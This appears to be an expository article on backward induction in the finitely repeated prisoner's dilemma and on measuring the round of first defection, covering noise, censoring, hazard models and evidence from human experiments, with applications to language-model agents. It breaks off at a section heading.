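# First-defection timing as evidence of learned backward induction in language-model agents

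## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and the argument from the last round

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised puzzles of this kind in 1950 at the RAND Corporation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the name and the version with prison sentences came from Albert Tucker, who wanted to explain the idea to an audience of psychologists.

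Two players can play the prisoner's dilemma several times in a row. If both know which round is the last, backward induction (reasoning from the last round back to the first) leads to defection in every round. Experimenters have studied whether people defect earlier as they repeat the whole series of rounds, and some have taken earlier defection as a sign that players are learning to reason backward. Researchers now apply the same test to language-model agents, which are programs in which a language model makes the choices.

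### One round

In each round, both players choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. The points below are from a common version of the game.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 points each | Player 0, partner 5 |
| **Player defects** | Player 5, partner 0 | 1 point each |

If the partner cooperates, a player earns 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the player earns 1 point by defecting and none by cooperating. A player who wants as many points as possible therefore defects whatever the partner does. The same holds for the partner, so both defect and get 1 point each, although they would each have got 3 if both had cooperated.

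Repeating the game lets players reward or punish each other for earlier moves, which they cannot do in a single round. A player can gain 2 extra points by defecting, but the partner may then defect in response, and the fear of losing the next round's 3 points can outweigh the gain. Whether that fear is justified depends on how the game ends.

### From round 10 back to round 1

David Hume described a small case of the problem long before anyone had named it. Two neighbouring farmers have corn that ripens on different days, and each needs the other's help with the harvest. If the farmer with the later crop helps today, the other will have nothing to gain by returning the favour tomorrow. He foresees this and doesn't help, and both lose part of their crop. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses the example to introduce backward reasoning, in which players work out what would happen at the last move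 and use the answer to decide the move before it.

The same two players now play ten rounds, and both know from the start that there will be ten. Each player's points add up over the rounds.

After round 10, neither player can repay or punish the other. The choice in that round is therefore the same as in a single-round game, so both players defect and earn 1 point each, whatever happened in rounds 1 to 9.

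Cooperating in round 9 cannot win the partner's cooperation in round 10, because the partner will defect then in any case. Each player will therefore get 1 point in round 10 whatever happens in round 9. Adding this point to every payoff for round 9 gives 6 for defecting and 4 for cooperating against a cooperator, and 2 for defecting and 1 for cooperating against a defector. Defecting is still better by the same margins, so both players defect in round 9.

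The same reasoning applies to round 8, where the 2 points from rounds 9 and 10 are already settled, and to each earlier round back to the first. The table shows this calculation for all ten rounds. Its last four columns give a player's total from each round to the end of the game.

| Round | Points settled for later rounds | Defect against cooperator | Cooperate with cooperator | Defect against defector | Cooperate with defector |
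|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 13 | 11 | 9 | 8 |
| 1 | 9 | 14 | 12 | 10 | 9 |

Both players end with 10 points, whereas ten rounds of cooperation would have earned them 30 each. This is the only outcome possible in a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Cao (2021) notes in *An epistemic approach to explaining cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that people in experiments still usually cooperate for at least part of the game.

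### What the argument depends on

The argument from the last round requires the game's length to be common knowledge, which means that both players know which round is the last, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in repeated games*, showed that cooperation can be part of an equilibrium when this condition fails only slightly. The players he studied are almost certain of the exact length and never wrong about it by more than a fixed number of rounds. The departure from common knowledge needed for cooperation shrinks exponentially as the game gets longer.

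The players must also care only about their own points. For a player who values the partner's points equally, mutual cooperation is worth 6, defecting against a cooperator 5, cooperating with a defector 5, and mutual defection 2. This player cooperates in round 10 even with no future rounds to consider. The calculation for round 9 then fails because it assumes that both players defect in round 10.

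Finally, the argument depends on common knowledge of rationality, which means that each player is rational, knows that the other is, knows that the other knows it, and so on. "Rational" here means only that a player picks whatever earns the most points given what the player believes. Most of the philosophical disputes about the argument concern the common-knowledge assumption. It is also the assumption that separates a player who defects only at the very end from one who defects throughout.

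### One step and ten steps

To defect in round 10, the player only has to notice that the partner has no later round in which to retaliate. This is last-round defection, the first step of backward induction, and it requires no prediction about the partner. Defecting in round 9 for the reason given above is harder, because the player must predict that the partner will defect in round 10 whatever happens in round 9. In round 8, the player must predict how the partner will reason in round 9, including the partner's own prediction about round 10.

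Cao worked out how many layers of belief it takes for a player to defect from a given round onward. A rational player defects in the last round. A player who also believes that the partner is rational, and keeps that belief as long as the partner's moves are consistent with it, defects in the last two. If the player further believes that the partner holds this same belief, the player defects in the last three. Each additional layer adds one round, so defecting from round 1 of a ten-round game takes nine layers on top of the player's own rationality. The result holds when the model allows a sufficiently wide range of beliefs.

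By the same theorem, a rational player with none of these further beliefs must defect in round 10 but may do anything before that. A player who expects the partner to forgive a defection in round 3 gains by defecting then, even without having thought about round 10. An early defection can therefore come from a player who has taken one step of the induction or all ten.

The steps are easier to see with threshold strategies. A player with a threshold of m cooperates until round m and defects from then on, but switches to permanent defection at once if either player defects sooner. Lindgren and Verendel (2013), in *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, used strategies of this type to represent different depths of backward induction. With the points above, the sums for ten rounds are as follows:

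- Against a partner who is willing to cooperate to the end, cooperating throughout earns 30 points. Defecting in round 10 alone earns 32.
- Against a partner who defects from round 10, defecting from round 10 earns 28 and defecting from round 9 earns 30.
- Against a partner who defects from round 9, defecting from round 9 earns 26 and defecting from round 8 earns 28.

Defecting one round before the partner always gains 2 points, down to round 1. When the partner catches up, both are worse off than before. Two players with the same threshold m earn 2m + 8 points each, so each player's score falls from 28 at a threshold of 10 to 10 at a threshold of 1. Lindgren and Verendel conclude that no fixed rule for when to stop cooperating can be best, since a rule that stops one round sooner would beat it.

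### A partner who cooperates in round 1

Suppose a player has followed the whole argument, defects in round 1, and sees that the partner cooperated. This contradicts common knowledge of rationality, the assumption behind all of the player's earlier predictions, but the player still has to predict what the partner will do in round 2. The partner may be confused, or may be ready to cooperate for a while with anyone who does the same. In the second case, defecting in every remaining round would earn the player fewer points than cooperating for a while. A partner who expects the player to reason this way has a reason to cooperate in round 1, which puts the case for defecting from the start in doubt.

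The difficulty arises because the players move more than once. Others can then learn about a player from that player's past moves, as Asheim (2022) explains in *Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox*. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Backward induction in games*, names Philip Reny, Ken Binmore, Cristina Bicchieri, and Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden as the main critics of backward induction from the late 1980s on. According to his summary, they argue that the assumptions needed to defend the method are implausible and perhaps incoherent.

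In *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality*, Robert Aumann (1995) proved that if common knowledge of rationality holds in a game of perfect information, play reaches the backward induction outcome. In such a game the players move one at a time and see every earlier move, as Hume's farmers do. Players in the prisoner's dilemma move simultaneously, so the theorem does not cover it directly. Catonini and Penta (2024), in *Backward Induction Reasoning beyond Backward Induction*, point out that backward induction is, strictly speaking, defined only for games of perfect information, and that its meaning elsewhere is unclear. Cao credits Pierpaolo Battigalli and Amanda Friedenberg with a close counterpart of the theorem for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If both players are rational and hold every layer of the beliefs described above, they defect in every round.

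In *Rationality and Backward Induction*, Binmore did not dispute Aumann's mathematics, but he thought the model left out the part that mattered, which was how players would respond to a departure from the recommended move. A rational player makes the recommended move because of what would happen after a different one. But a different move would be evidence of irrationality, and the other players would be foolish to ignore it when planning their response. Aumann had insisted that his conclusions did not cover what players would do after such a move. Binmore answered that, without knowing this, nobody can say whether the recommended move is rational.

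In a later note, *On the Centipede Game*, Aumann (1998) called the objection unsound and gave a proof for the centipede game that avoids it. In this game, Ann and Bob take turns, and each can stop the game or pass. Ann can stop at once with 2 points for herself and 1 for Bob. If she passes, Bob can stop with 4 for himself and 1 for Ann, and if he passes too, Ann can stop with 4 for herself and 3 for Bob. The stakes keep rising in this way. The proof concerns the last turn that the players could reach under common knowledge of rationality. If that turn came after Ann's first, whoever moved just before it would have known that the game was about to stop, and would have earned 1 point more by stopping first. So the last turn reached must be Ann's first, and she stops at once. The proof includes no claim about how anyone would behave at a turn that nobody reaches.

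This shows that common knowledge of rationality rules out an opening pass. It doesn't settle what Bob should do if Ann passes anyway, which was Binmore's question. In *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games*, Reny (1995) used a particular game of perfect information to argue that a player can have good reason to depart from backward induction even when rationality is common belief at the start. The possibility that this common belief might not last through the whole game is enough, and Reny showed that it cannot last through every possible course of play.

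In *Substantive rationality and backward induction*, Halpern (2016) compared Aumann's theorem with an opposite result by Robert Stalnaker and found that part of the disagreement comes from how the two men interpret the phrase "if the player were to reach this point". Halpern's model allows both results, each under its own assumptions. Binmore moved some way towards Aumann in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012), where he argued that Aumann's claim can be justified if "knowledge" is given a suitable new meaning.

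Early cooperation is poor evidence that a player cannot do backward induction. A player may understand every step from round 10 back to round 1 and still cooperate at first, because the player doubts that the partner has understood the argument or will act on it.

### The claim about learning

An episode is one complete game of ten rounds. A player's first-defection round, τ (tau), is the earliest round of an episode in which that player defects. A player who has taken only the first step of backward induction, and whose partner cooperates throughout, has τ = 10, while a player who acts on the full argument has τ = 1. If the same players go through many episodes and τ falls from 10 to 9 and then to 8, they appear to be working back through the table one row at a time.

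When people's first defection, in round τ, moved earlier over episodes, economists inferred that they had learned backward induction, and in 2026 researchers extended this inference to language-model agents. Such an agent receives the rules, its goal and the history of play as text, much as in the experiments in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026). It returns one choice, and the program that runs the game adds the result to the history before requesting the next choice.

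## How the round of first defection is defined and computed

A player's first-defection round, τ, depends only on that player's own choices in one episode. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, gave the formula for language-model agents that each meet several partners. For player i facing partner j in an episode of H rounds:

τ(i→j) = the smallest t from 1 to H such that i defects against j in round t

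τ(i→j) = H + 1 if i never defects against j

Four ten-round sequences, with C for cooperation and D for defection, show how the formula works.

| Choices in rounds 1 to 10 | Rounds of cooperation | τ |
|---|---|---|
| CCCCCCCCDD | 8 | 9 |
| CDCCCCCCCC | 9 | 2 |
| DDDDDDDDDD | 0 | 1 |
| CCCCCCCCCC | 10 | 11 |

The second player cooperated more often than the first but has a much lower τ, because moves after the first D don't affect τ. For this reason, *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) also reports the round of last cooperation and the share of play that fits a threshold strategy. The second player's round of last cooperation is 10.

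Sequences like the second one do occur. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, paired students for 60 seconds at a time and let them switch between cooperation and defection at any time. Once behaviour had settled, about 30 percent of the records contained one break from mutual cooperation and another 21 percent contained two or more. Even in records with five or more breaks, mutual cooperation typically ended for good with less than three seconds left. When a player defected before the last ten seconds, the defector returned to cooperation in 82 percent of cases. Friedman and Oprea attributed these early defections mostly to brief errors or boredom, and some looked like tests of whether the partner was paying attention. One player in their examples defected at about 35 seconds, soon returned to cooperation, and defected for the last time with two or three seconds to go. A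 measure based on the first defection would put this player at about 35 seconds.

Early defections did little damage in that experiment because the partner usually responded in less than a second and the pair could resume cooperating just as fast. In a ten-round game, testing the partner by defecting takes up at least a whole round, so people have more reason to avoid it.

### One value per player or one per pair

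Each player in a game has their own value of τ, and some researchers record only the smaller of the two. Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) did this in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* for ten-round games between randomly paired people. If one player first defected in round 9 and the other in round 10, they recorded 9 for the game.

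The pair's value is never higher than either player's, so the mean over pairs is usually lower than the mean over players for the same games. Two studies can therefore report different means for identical play if one averages over pairs and the other over players.

If the players in a pair decide independently, the probability for the pair can be computed from the probability for one player, and vice versa. A game gets past round t without a defection only if both players would have cooperated that far, so the pair's probability is the square of the single player's. Mao and colleagues used this to estimate how many people were conditional cooperators, who never defect first. About 16 percent of games had no defection, which implies that 40 percent of players were conditional cooperators, since 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. They then classified each person based on several hundred games and found 36 conditional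 cooperators among 94 players, or 38 percent. The close match suggests that independence was a reasonable assumption for their randomly paired, anonymous players.

### Games with no defection

Assigning H + 1 to a game without a defection is a convention that Embrey and colleagues also followed. Leaving these games out would remove the most cooperative players from the mean. Assigning them H would give a player who cooperates to the end the same value as one who first defects in the last round, which would hide the first step of backward induction. With H + 1, τ − 1 is always the number of rounds in which the player cooperated before first defecting, from 0 for all D to 10 for all C.

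The convention counts the gap between 10 and 11 as one round, the same as the gap between 9 and 10. But a move from 11 to 10 means that a player has begun to defect first, or has noticed the last round, whereas a move from 10 to 9 means that the player defects one round sooner. Mao and colleagues separated these cases by plotting games without a defection in their own bar.

Values of τ from games of different lengths are not comparable. In a four-round game, τ = 5 means full cooperation, but in a ten-round game it means the agent first defected in round 5. Counting from the end, as H + 1 − τ, gives 0 for full cooperation and 1 for last-round defection in a game of any length.

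### The mean and the distribution

In a ten-round game, a group in which half the players defect from round 1 and half never defect has a mean τ of 6, the same as a group in which everyone first defects in round 6. The full distribution, meaning the share of players or pairs at each value from 1 to 11, distinguishes the two groups.

Something similar happened in one of the games that Embrey and colleagues ran, which had eight rounds and payoffs that favoured cooperation. The mean τ was 5.3 over both the first 15 episodes and the later ones because two changes offset each other. Fewer pairs broke down in round 1, which raised the mean, while the most common round of breakdown among the other pairs moved earlier by about one round every ten episodes, which lowered it.

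They also calculated the mean for only the pairs in which both players cooperated in round 1, and this mean did fall with experience. Leaving out the early defectors makes the later movement easier to see, but the sample then changes from episode to episode, because players who used to defect at once enter it when they learn to cooperate at the start. If these newcomers defect sooner than the others, the mean falls even if no one in the original group defects any earlier. Following the same players through all episodes avoids this problem.

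### What random defections do to τ

Suppose a player intends to cooperate throughout but defects by accident with probability e in each round, whatever the round and whatever happened before. The probability of getting through t rounds without a slip is (1 − e)^t. The mean of τ is the sum of these probabilities for t = 0, 1, 2 and so on up to H:

mean τ = 1 + (1 − e) + (1 − e)² + … + (1 − e)^H = (1 − (1 − e)^(H+1)) / e

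If two players slip independently, each with probability e per round, the probability that at least one slips in a given round is 1 − (1 − e)². Substituting this for e gives the mean for the pair. The results for ten rounds follow.

| Chance of a slip per round (e) | Mean τ per player | Mean τ per pair | Games in which the player never slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.47 | 9.97 | 90% |
| 0.02 | 9.96 | 9.06 | 82% |
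| 0.05 | 8.62 | 6.94 | 60% |
| 0.10 | 6.86 | 4.74 | 35% |
| 0.20 | 4.57 | 2.76 | 11% |

If the rate of slips rises from 5 to 10 percent, the player's cooperation rate falls only from 95 to 90 percent, but mean τ falls by 1.8 rounds. The calculation doesn't involve the last round, yet a researcher who saw only the two means of τ could easily mistake the drop for unraveling, the spread of defection from the last round toward earlier ones.

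Longer games make τ more sensitive to noise because the agent has more chances to slip. With a slip rate of 5 percent, mean τ is about half a round below its maximum in a four-round game and 2.4 rounds below it in a ten-round game.

At each step, a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and the program usually draws one at random, so the same prompt can lead to C on one run and D on another. Jung and colleagues warn that early random defections and switching back and forth make unraveling harder to detect from τ alone.

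Noise can also hide unraveling. Embrey and colleagues give the example of a person who always intends to cooperate for four rounds and defect from the fifth. At first this person carries out the plan with a probability of 0.6, and later always does. Mean τ rises with experience, even though the plan stays the same.

Slips can even make mean τ move in the opposite direction from the threshold. For a player who has a threshold of m and slips at rate e, and whose partner doesn't defect first, mean τ is (1 − (1 − e)^m) / e. With a threshold of 9 and slips in 5 percent of rounds, this is 7.40. If the player then lowers the threshold to 8 but slips in only 1 percent of rounds, mean τ rises to 7.73, so the player appears to be shifting toward later defection.

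To deal with this, Embrey and colleagues estimated a learning model for each person that separated the choice of strategy from errors in carrying it out. The error rate could shrink with experience or stay constant.

### When the partner defects first

A player's first defection can also be a response to the partner's. Suppose a player plans to defect from round 9, but the partner defects in round 6 and the player retaliates in round 7, so the player's τ is 7. Because the player still cooperated in round 6, we can infer that the planned round was 7 or later, but not that it was 9. Statisticians call this record censored because the partner's defection cut the observation short, leaving only the earliest round the plan could have been for.

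Because of retaliation, a change in one player's behaviour can alter the τ of others. If five agents all have a threshold of 10 and every pair plays once per episode, the ten games give 20 values of τ, all equal to 10. If one agent then lowers its threshold to 5, it defects in round 5 against each of its four partners, and they respond in round 6. The mean of the 20 values falls from 10 to 8.2, even though the other four agents have not changed their strategies.

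Noise has a larger effect for the same reason. With a 5 percent slip rate and no retaliation, mean τ per player is 8.62. If each player also responds to the partner's first slip by defecting for good, the mean drops to 7.25.

Retaliators therefore need separate treatment from first movers. A first mover is a player who defects when nobody in the game has defected in an earlier round. If both players first defect in the same round, both are first movers, since neither could have seen the other's choice. For every other player, the record ends in the round when the partner defects, even if the player keeps cooperating afterwards.

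Excluding the retaliators would remove too many players with late thresholds, because those players are more likely to meet a partner who defects sooner. Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live, can use the incomplete records.

### The hazard in each round

The hazard of first defection in round t is the probability that a player who has not yet defected does so in that round. To exclude retaliation, the estimate uses only unbroken games, in which neither player has defected before round t. It is the number of players in these games who defect in round t divided by the number of players in them at the start of the round.

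Imagine 100 players in 50 random pairs. Of these players, 20 percent have a threshold of 8, 40 percent a threshold of 9 and 20 percent a threshold of 10, and the remaining 20 percent never defect first. If the pairs turn out exactly as chance predicts, the counts are these:

| Round | Players in unbroken games | First movers in this round | Hazard | Estimated share who would not yet have defected |
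|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 100 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 64 | 32 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 16 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

In round 8, 20 players defect, and 16 of them have a partner who was still cooperating. The defectors and those 16 partners leave the count, 36 players in all, so 64 remain. The last column is the running product of each round's chance of not defecting, which is 0.8 after round 8, 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 after round 9, and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 after round 10. This calculation, the Kaplan–Meier method, recovers the 20 percent of players who never defect first.

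Most of the 20 cooperative players met someone who defected before the last round, and they retaliated. As a result, only 8 of the 100 players have τ = 11, and counting raw values of τ would put the share of cooperators at 8 percent instead of 20 percent.

The method works only if the round in which the partner ends the record is unrelated to the round in which the player would have defected. This is plausible when strangers are paired at random, but less so for two copies of one language model that have read the same history, since anything in that history that makes one copy defect sooner probably affects the other too.

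There may also be few players left by the final rounds, which would make the hazard estimates for those rounds imprecise. The hazard of 0.50 for round 10 above is based on 16 players, so its 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.25 to 0.75.

The hazard of defection in a given round should be calculated using only the games that reached that round. *Cooperation among an anonymous group protected Bitcoin during failures of decentralization* (2022) includes an experiment with a game of up to eight rounds in which defection in the first round ended play. Of 438 games, 38 ended in the first round, a hazard of 8.7 percent. Of the 224 games that lasted all eight rounds, 78 finished with a defection, a hazard of 34.8 percent. Dividing the 78 by all 438 games would give 18 percent and understate how likely players were to defect once they had reached the last round.

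Noise and unraveling produce different hazards. A player who defects by mistake with probability e in each round has a constant hazard of e, and more noise raises the hazard equally in every round. With threshold strategies, the hazard is low at first and peaks near the end of the game. As cooperation unravels, the peak moves from round 10 to round 9 and then to round 8, while the hazard in the first few rounds changes little.

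Random slips and thresholds can produce the same mean τ. A slip rate of 10 percent gives a mean of 6.86. A group without noise has the same mean if 14 percent of players have a threshold of 6, the rest have a threshold of 7, and their partners never defect first. The hazard is 0.10 in every round for the noisy group, while for the other group it is 0 through round 5, 0.14 in round 6 and 1 in round 7.

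Noise produces a flat hazard only if all players are equally prone to slips. Suppose half of them slip in 20 percent of rounds and half in 2 percent, and nobody retaliates. The hazard is 11 percent in round 1 but falls to 4.5 percent by round 10, because most of the players who slip often have already defected and are no longer counted. A falling hazard can therefore come from noise alone, but noise can produce a sharp rise in the last rounds only if slip rates depend on the round.

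### Testing for a trend across episodes

Even when measured correctly, τ varies by chance from one episode to the next. To test whether it is changing by more than chance, one can group the episodes into blocks and compare the distributions. Mao and colleagues did this for an experiment that ran for 20 weekdays, with 20 games per person per day. They compared each day with the next using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, whose statistic is the largest gap between the cumulative shares in two samples. If 20 percent of games had a defection by round 8 on one day and 35 percent did on the next, and no other round showed a larger gap, the statistic would be 0.15.

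The differences were significant over the first week but not afterwards. Mao and colleagues point out that an insignificant result may only mean that the change was too small to detect. A slow drift could go unnoticed from one day to the next and still add up over two weeks, so comparing the first and last blocks of a supposedly stable period is also worthwhile.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is designed for continuous measurements, but τ, the round of first defection, takes only whole numbers. The analysis was therefore repeated with the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks the values, and the results were broadly similar. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test also responds to changes in either direction, so a significant result has to be read together with the distributions. During the first week, for example, defections in round 1 became rarer while the most common round of first defection moved earlier,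 and both changes contribute to the difference between days.

With a hazard model, one can ask in which rounds the change took place. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applied such a model to language-model agents in episodes of up to 20 steps, where the event of interest was an agent's first "claim", which ended its episode. The data contain one line for each agent at each step it reached, and the model is a logistic regression:

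log(h / (1 − h)) = α_t + βX

Here h is the hazard at step t, α_t is a separate baseline for each step, and X describes the experimental conditions. The coefficient β is the effect of a condition on the log-odds of a claim.

To study τ, the data would need one row per player for each round played before anyone has defected, with defection as the event and the episode number added to X. A positive β would mean that the rate of first defection tends to rise over episodes. Both more frequent slips and unraveling would produce this rise, and a single coefficient for all rounds can't distinguish them, so the model needs a separate episode effect for each round. Under unraveling, the hazard should rise over the episodes first in round 9 and then in round 8, with little change in rounds 1 to 5.

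*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* treated agents as censored at step 20 if they never claimed. Censoring makes sense if an agent might have claimed at step 21. A ten-round prisoner's dilemma with a known last round has no round 11, so cooperating to the end is a complete outcome.

The choice affects one of that work's summary figures, the restricted mean survival time, which is the area under the Kaplan–Meier curve up to the last step. If the area is computed for τ up to round H, a player who defects in the last round and one who never defects both get the value H. Extending the area by one round distinguishes the two players and gives the same mean as the H + 1 convention.

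These tests all need an accurate count of independent observations. Mao and colleagues treated the games played on one day as independent, but about 900 games a day came from only about 100 people, so their results are probably less statistically significant than reported. Embrey and colleagues allowed for lasting differences between individuals and for correlation among participants in the same laboratory session. They had only three sessions for each version of the game, which is few for this kind of correction, but their main findings held under other specifications.

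The problem is more serious for language models. Five agents that all play each other produce 20 values of τ per episode. If every pair of these values has a correlation of 0.3, the variance of their mean is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7 times what it would be for independent values. The 20 values then give about as much information about the mean as three independent values would.

One remedy is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the data, with replacement, and measures how much the result varies. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) calculated confidence intervals by resampling agents instead of single choices, which keeps each agent's choices together. This accounts for the similarity between one agent's choices but not for the influence agents have on each other, which can last in repeated games. If one agent happens to defect early in episode 3,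 its partners see this, and it may appear in the history they read before episode 4. The whole group can then drift toward earlier defection.

For such a group, the independent unit is the complete run, from an empty history to the last episode. A researcher can calculate one figure for each run, such as the mean τ in the last ten episodes minus the mean in the first ten, and test whether these figures tend to be negative. If there were no trend, each run would be equally likely to go up or down, and the chance that six runs would all go in the same direction would be about 3 percent. A single run of several hundred episodes counts as one observation in this test, however smooth its decline.

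## What the measure has shown in human players

Two early experiments gave opposite results on whether people defect earlier with practice. In Selten and Stoecker's *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames* (1986), 35 students played 25 episodes of ten rounds each. The average round in which they intended to defect fell from 9.2 in episode 13 to 7.4 in episode 25. In Andreoni and Miller's *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993), a group of 14 people played 20 ten-round episodes, and mean τ rose from 1.50 in the first episode to 5.50 in the last.

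Economists came to read the 1986 result as a sign of backward induction. Alvin Roth summarised it in 1988, writing that players first learned to cooperate and later learned "about the dangers of not defecting first". Embrey and colleagues describe players defecting one round before they expect their partner to as the building block of backward induction. Selten and Stoecker themselves explained the shift more cautiously, with a learning model in which players move their planned defection by a round depending on what the last partner did. They left open whether cooperation would ever disappear completely.

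Differences in payoffs can hardly explain the disagreement. To compare games, Embrey and colleagues rescale the points so that a round of mutual cooperation is worth 1 and a round of mutual defection 0. Two numbers then describe the game:

g = (T − P) / (R − P) − 1

l = (P − S) / (R − P)

Here R is each player's payoff when both cooperate, and P is the payoff when both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets T, and the cooperator gets S. So g is the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator, and l is the loss from cooperating against a defector. With the points used so far (3, 1, 5 and 0), g is 1 and l is 0.5. The payments in the 1986 experiment give g = 1.7 and l = 1.2, and those in the 1993 experiment give 1.67 and 1.33. Since these values are close and both games had ten rounds, the results more likely differ because the two pairs of researchers measured different things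 at different stages of learning.

### Asking players what they intended

Selten and Stoecker put each student in a separate room and took their choices by intercom, with "high price" meaning cooperation and "low price" meaning defection. The students also predicted their partner's choices and wrote down a reason for each of their own. These notes helped deal with censoring by partners who defected first.

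When a student defected before the partner or in the same round, Selten and Stoecker assumed the student had intended to defect in that round. In 198 of 621 cases, the partner defected first. They found the student's plan in the written reasons in 84 of these cases. In the other 114, almost one in five of all cases, they estimated it from the student's predictions, earlier behaviour and earlier reasons. They assigned the value 11 to a student who planned never to defect.

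An episode counted if both players cooperated for at least four rounds in a row, at least one then defected, and both defected from then on. Episodes in which both cooperated to the end also counted. Few early episodes qualified, but 89 of the last 90 did.

In *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel criticise the measure for depending partly on inferred intentions. They also object that the sample changes from episode to episode, so the average could fall because different people enter it.

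The objection about the sample is weak for most of the later data. The students played in six closed groups of six, although the experimenters had led them to believe that 26 people were taking part and that they would not play the same partner twice. In groups III to VI, every episode from the 13th on had the required form, so the same 24 students supplied all the values for those groups from then on, and the averages still fell.

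| Group | Mean intended round, episode 13 | Episode 19 | Episode 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 7.8 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| II | 9.2 | 8.2 | 7.5 |
| III | 10.2 | 9.8 | 9.0 |
| IV | 7.3 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| V | 10.0 | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| VI | 10.3 | 9.7 | 8.2 |

No student met anyone from another group, so the six averages are independent, and it is unlikely that all six would have fallen without a trend. Group II differed slightly because the experimenters replaced an absent student with a fixed strategy that never defected first. Because the groups were small, individual students also had a large effect on the averages. In group III, the average fell in episode 25, the last episode, only because one student switched from never defecting to defecting in round 6.

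The groups also ended far apart, between 5.5 and 9.0. That range is wider than the fall within any one group, so the round in which a player planned to defect in episode 25 depended heavily on the player's group.

Selten and Stoecker observed that students had to learn to cooperate before they discovered the advantage of defecting near the end. The study's averages begin at episode 13, when most of the students had already learned to cooperate. Andreoni and Miller's figures begin at episode 1, when only 36 percent of players cooperated in the first round. By episode 20 that share had risen to 86 percent, an increase large enough to raise mean τ whatever happens in the last few rounds.

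### Learning to play a threshold strategy

Embrey and colleagues also found this pattern when they reanalysed data from five other experiments, which had 340 participants in total. These were by Andreoni and Miller, by Pedro Dal Bó, by Friedman and Oprea, by Yoella Bereby-Meyer and Alvin Roth, and by Russell Cooper and colleagues. The Friedman and Oprea data come from eight-round games that they ran for comparison with their continuous game.

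The table gives mean τ in the first and last episodes and the share of play that fits a threshold strategy.

| Experiment | Rounds | g | l | Mean τ, first episode | Mean τ, last episode | Threshold play, first | Threshold play, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dal Bó | 2 | 1.17 | 0.83 | 1.21 | 1.20 | – | – |
| Dal Bó | 2 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.42 | 1.14 | – | – |
| Dal Bó | 4 | 1.17 | 0.83 | 1.99 | 1.58 | 68% | 80% |
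| Dal Bó | 4 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.76 | 1.61 | 68% | 78% |
| Friedman and Oprea | 8 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.27 | 3.53 | 43% | 90% |
| Friedman and Oprea | 8 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 2.77 | 3.67 | 43% | 90% |
| Friedman and Oprea | 8 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2.83 | 4.43 | 37% | 77% |
| Friedman and Oprea | 8 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 3.10 | 6.07 | 47% | 87% |
| Bereby-Meyer and Roth | 10 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 3.19 | 7.39 | 42% | 81% |
| Andreoni and Miller | 10 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 5.50 | 29% | 79% |
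| Cooper and colleagues | 10 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 4.63 | 5.53 | 30% | 50% |

Mean τ fell in every game of two or four rounds and rose in every game of eight or ten. Threshold play became more common in every game for which there are figures, though it reached only 50 percent among Cooper's participants, who played just two episodes. In the long games, less than half of the play in the first episode fitted a threshold strategy, because many players switched back and forth between cooperation and defection. As they stopped switching, stray early defections disappeared and τ rose. Someone who looked only at τ could therefore wrongly conclude that people learn backward induction in short games and the opposite in long ones.

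Meanwhile, last-round cooperation fell from 14 percent to zero in Andreoni and Miller's data and from 22 to 7 percent in Bereby-Meyer and Roth's. In both experiments, cooperation in each of the rounds just before the last rose at first, then fell once players had largely stopped cooperating in the round after it. This pattern, called unraveling, occurred in Andreoni and Miller's experiment while mean τ rose by four rounds.

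In the centipede game, a player who stops cannot return to cooperation, so the rules force everyone to use a threshold strategy from the start. According to Embrey and colleagues, most people in these experiments learn to stop earlier, although in one well-known study fewer than 10 percent stopped at the first opportunity even after ten episodes. They suggest that early trends in the two games differ because centipede players skip the first stage of learning, in which players come to use threshold strategies.

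Early defection can also become rarer within a few episodes. In the eight-round game from *Cooperation among an anonymous group protected Bitcoin during failures of decentralization*, the round-1 defection rate fell from 13.0 percent in the first repetition to 5.0 percent in the fifth. The evidence for a decline is borderline (p = 0.053, comparing the first two repetitions with the last two).

### Two measures to read alongside τ

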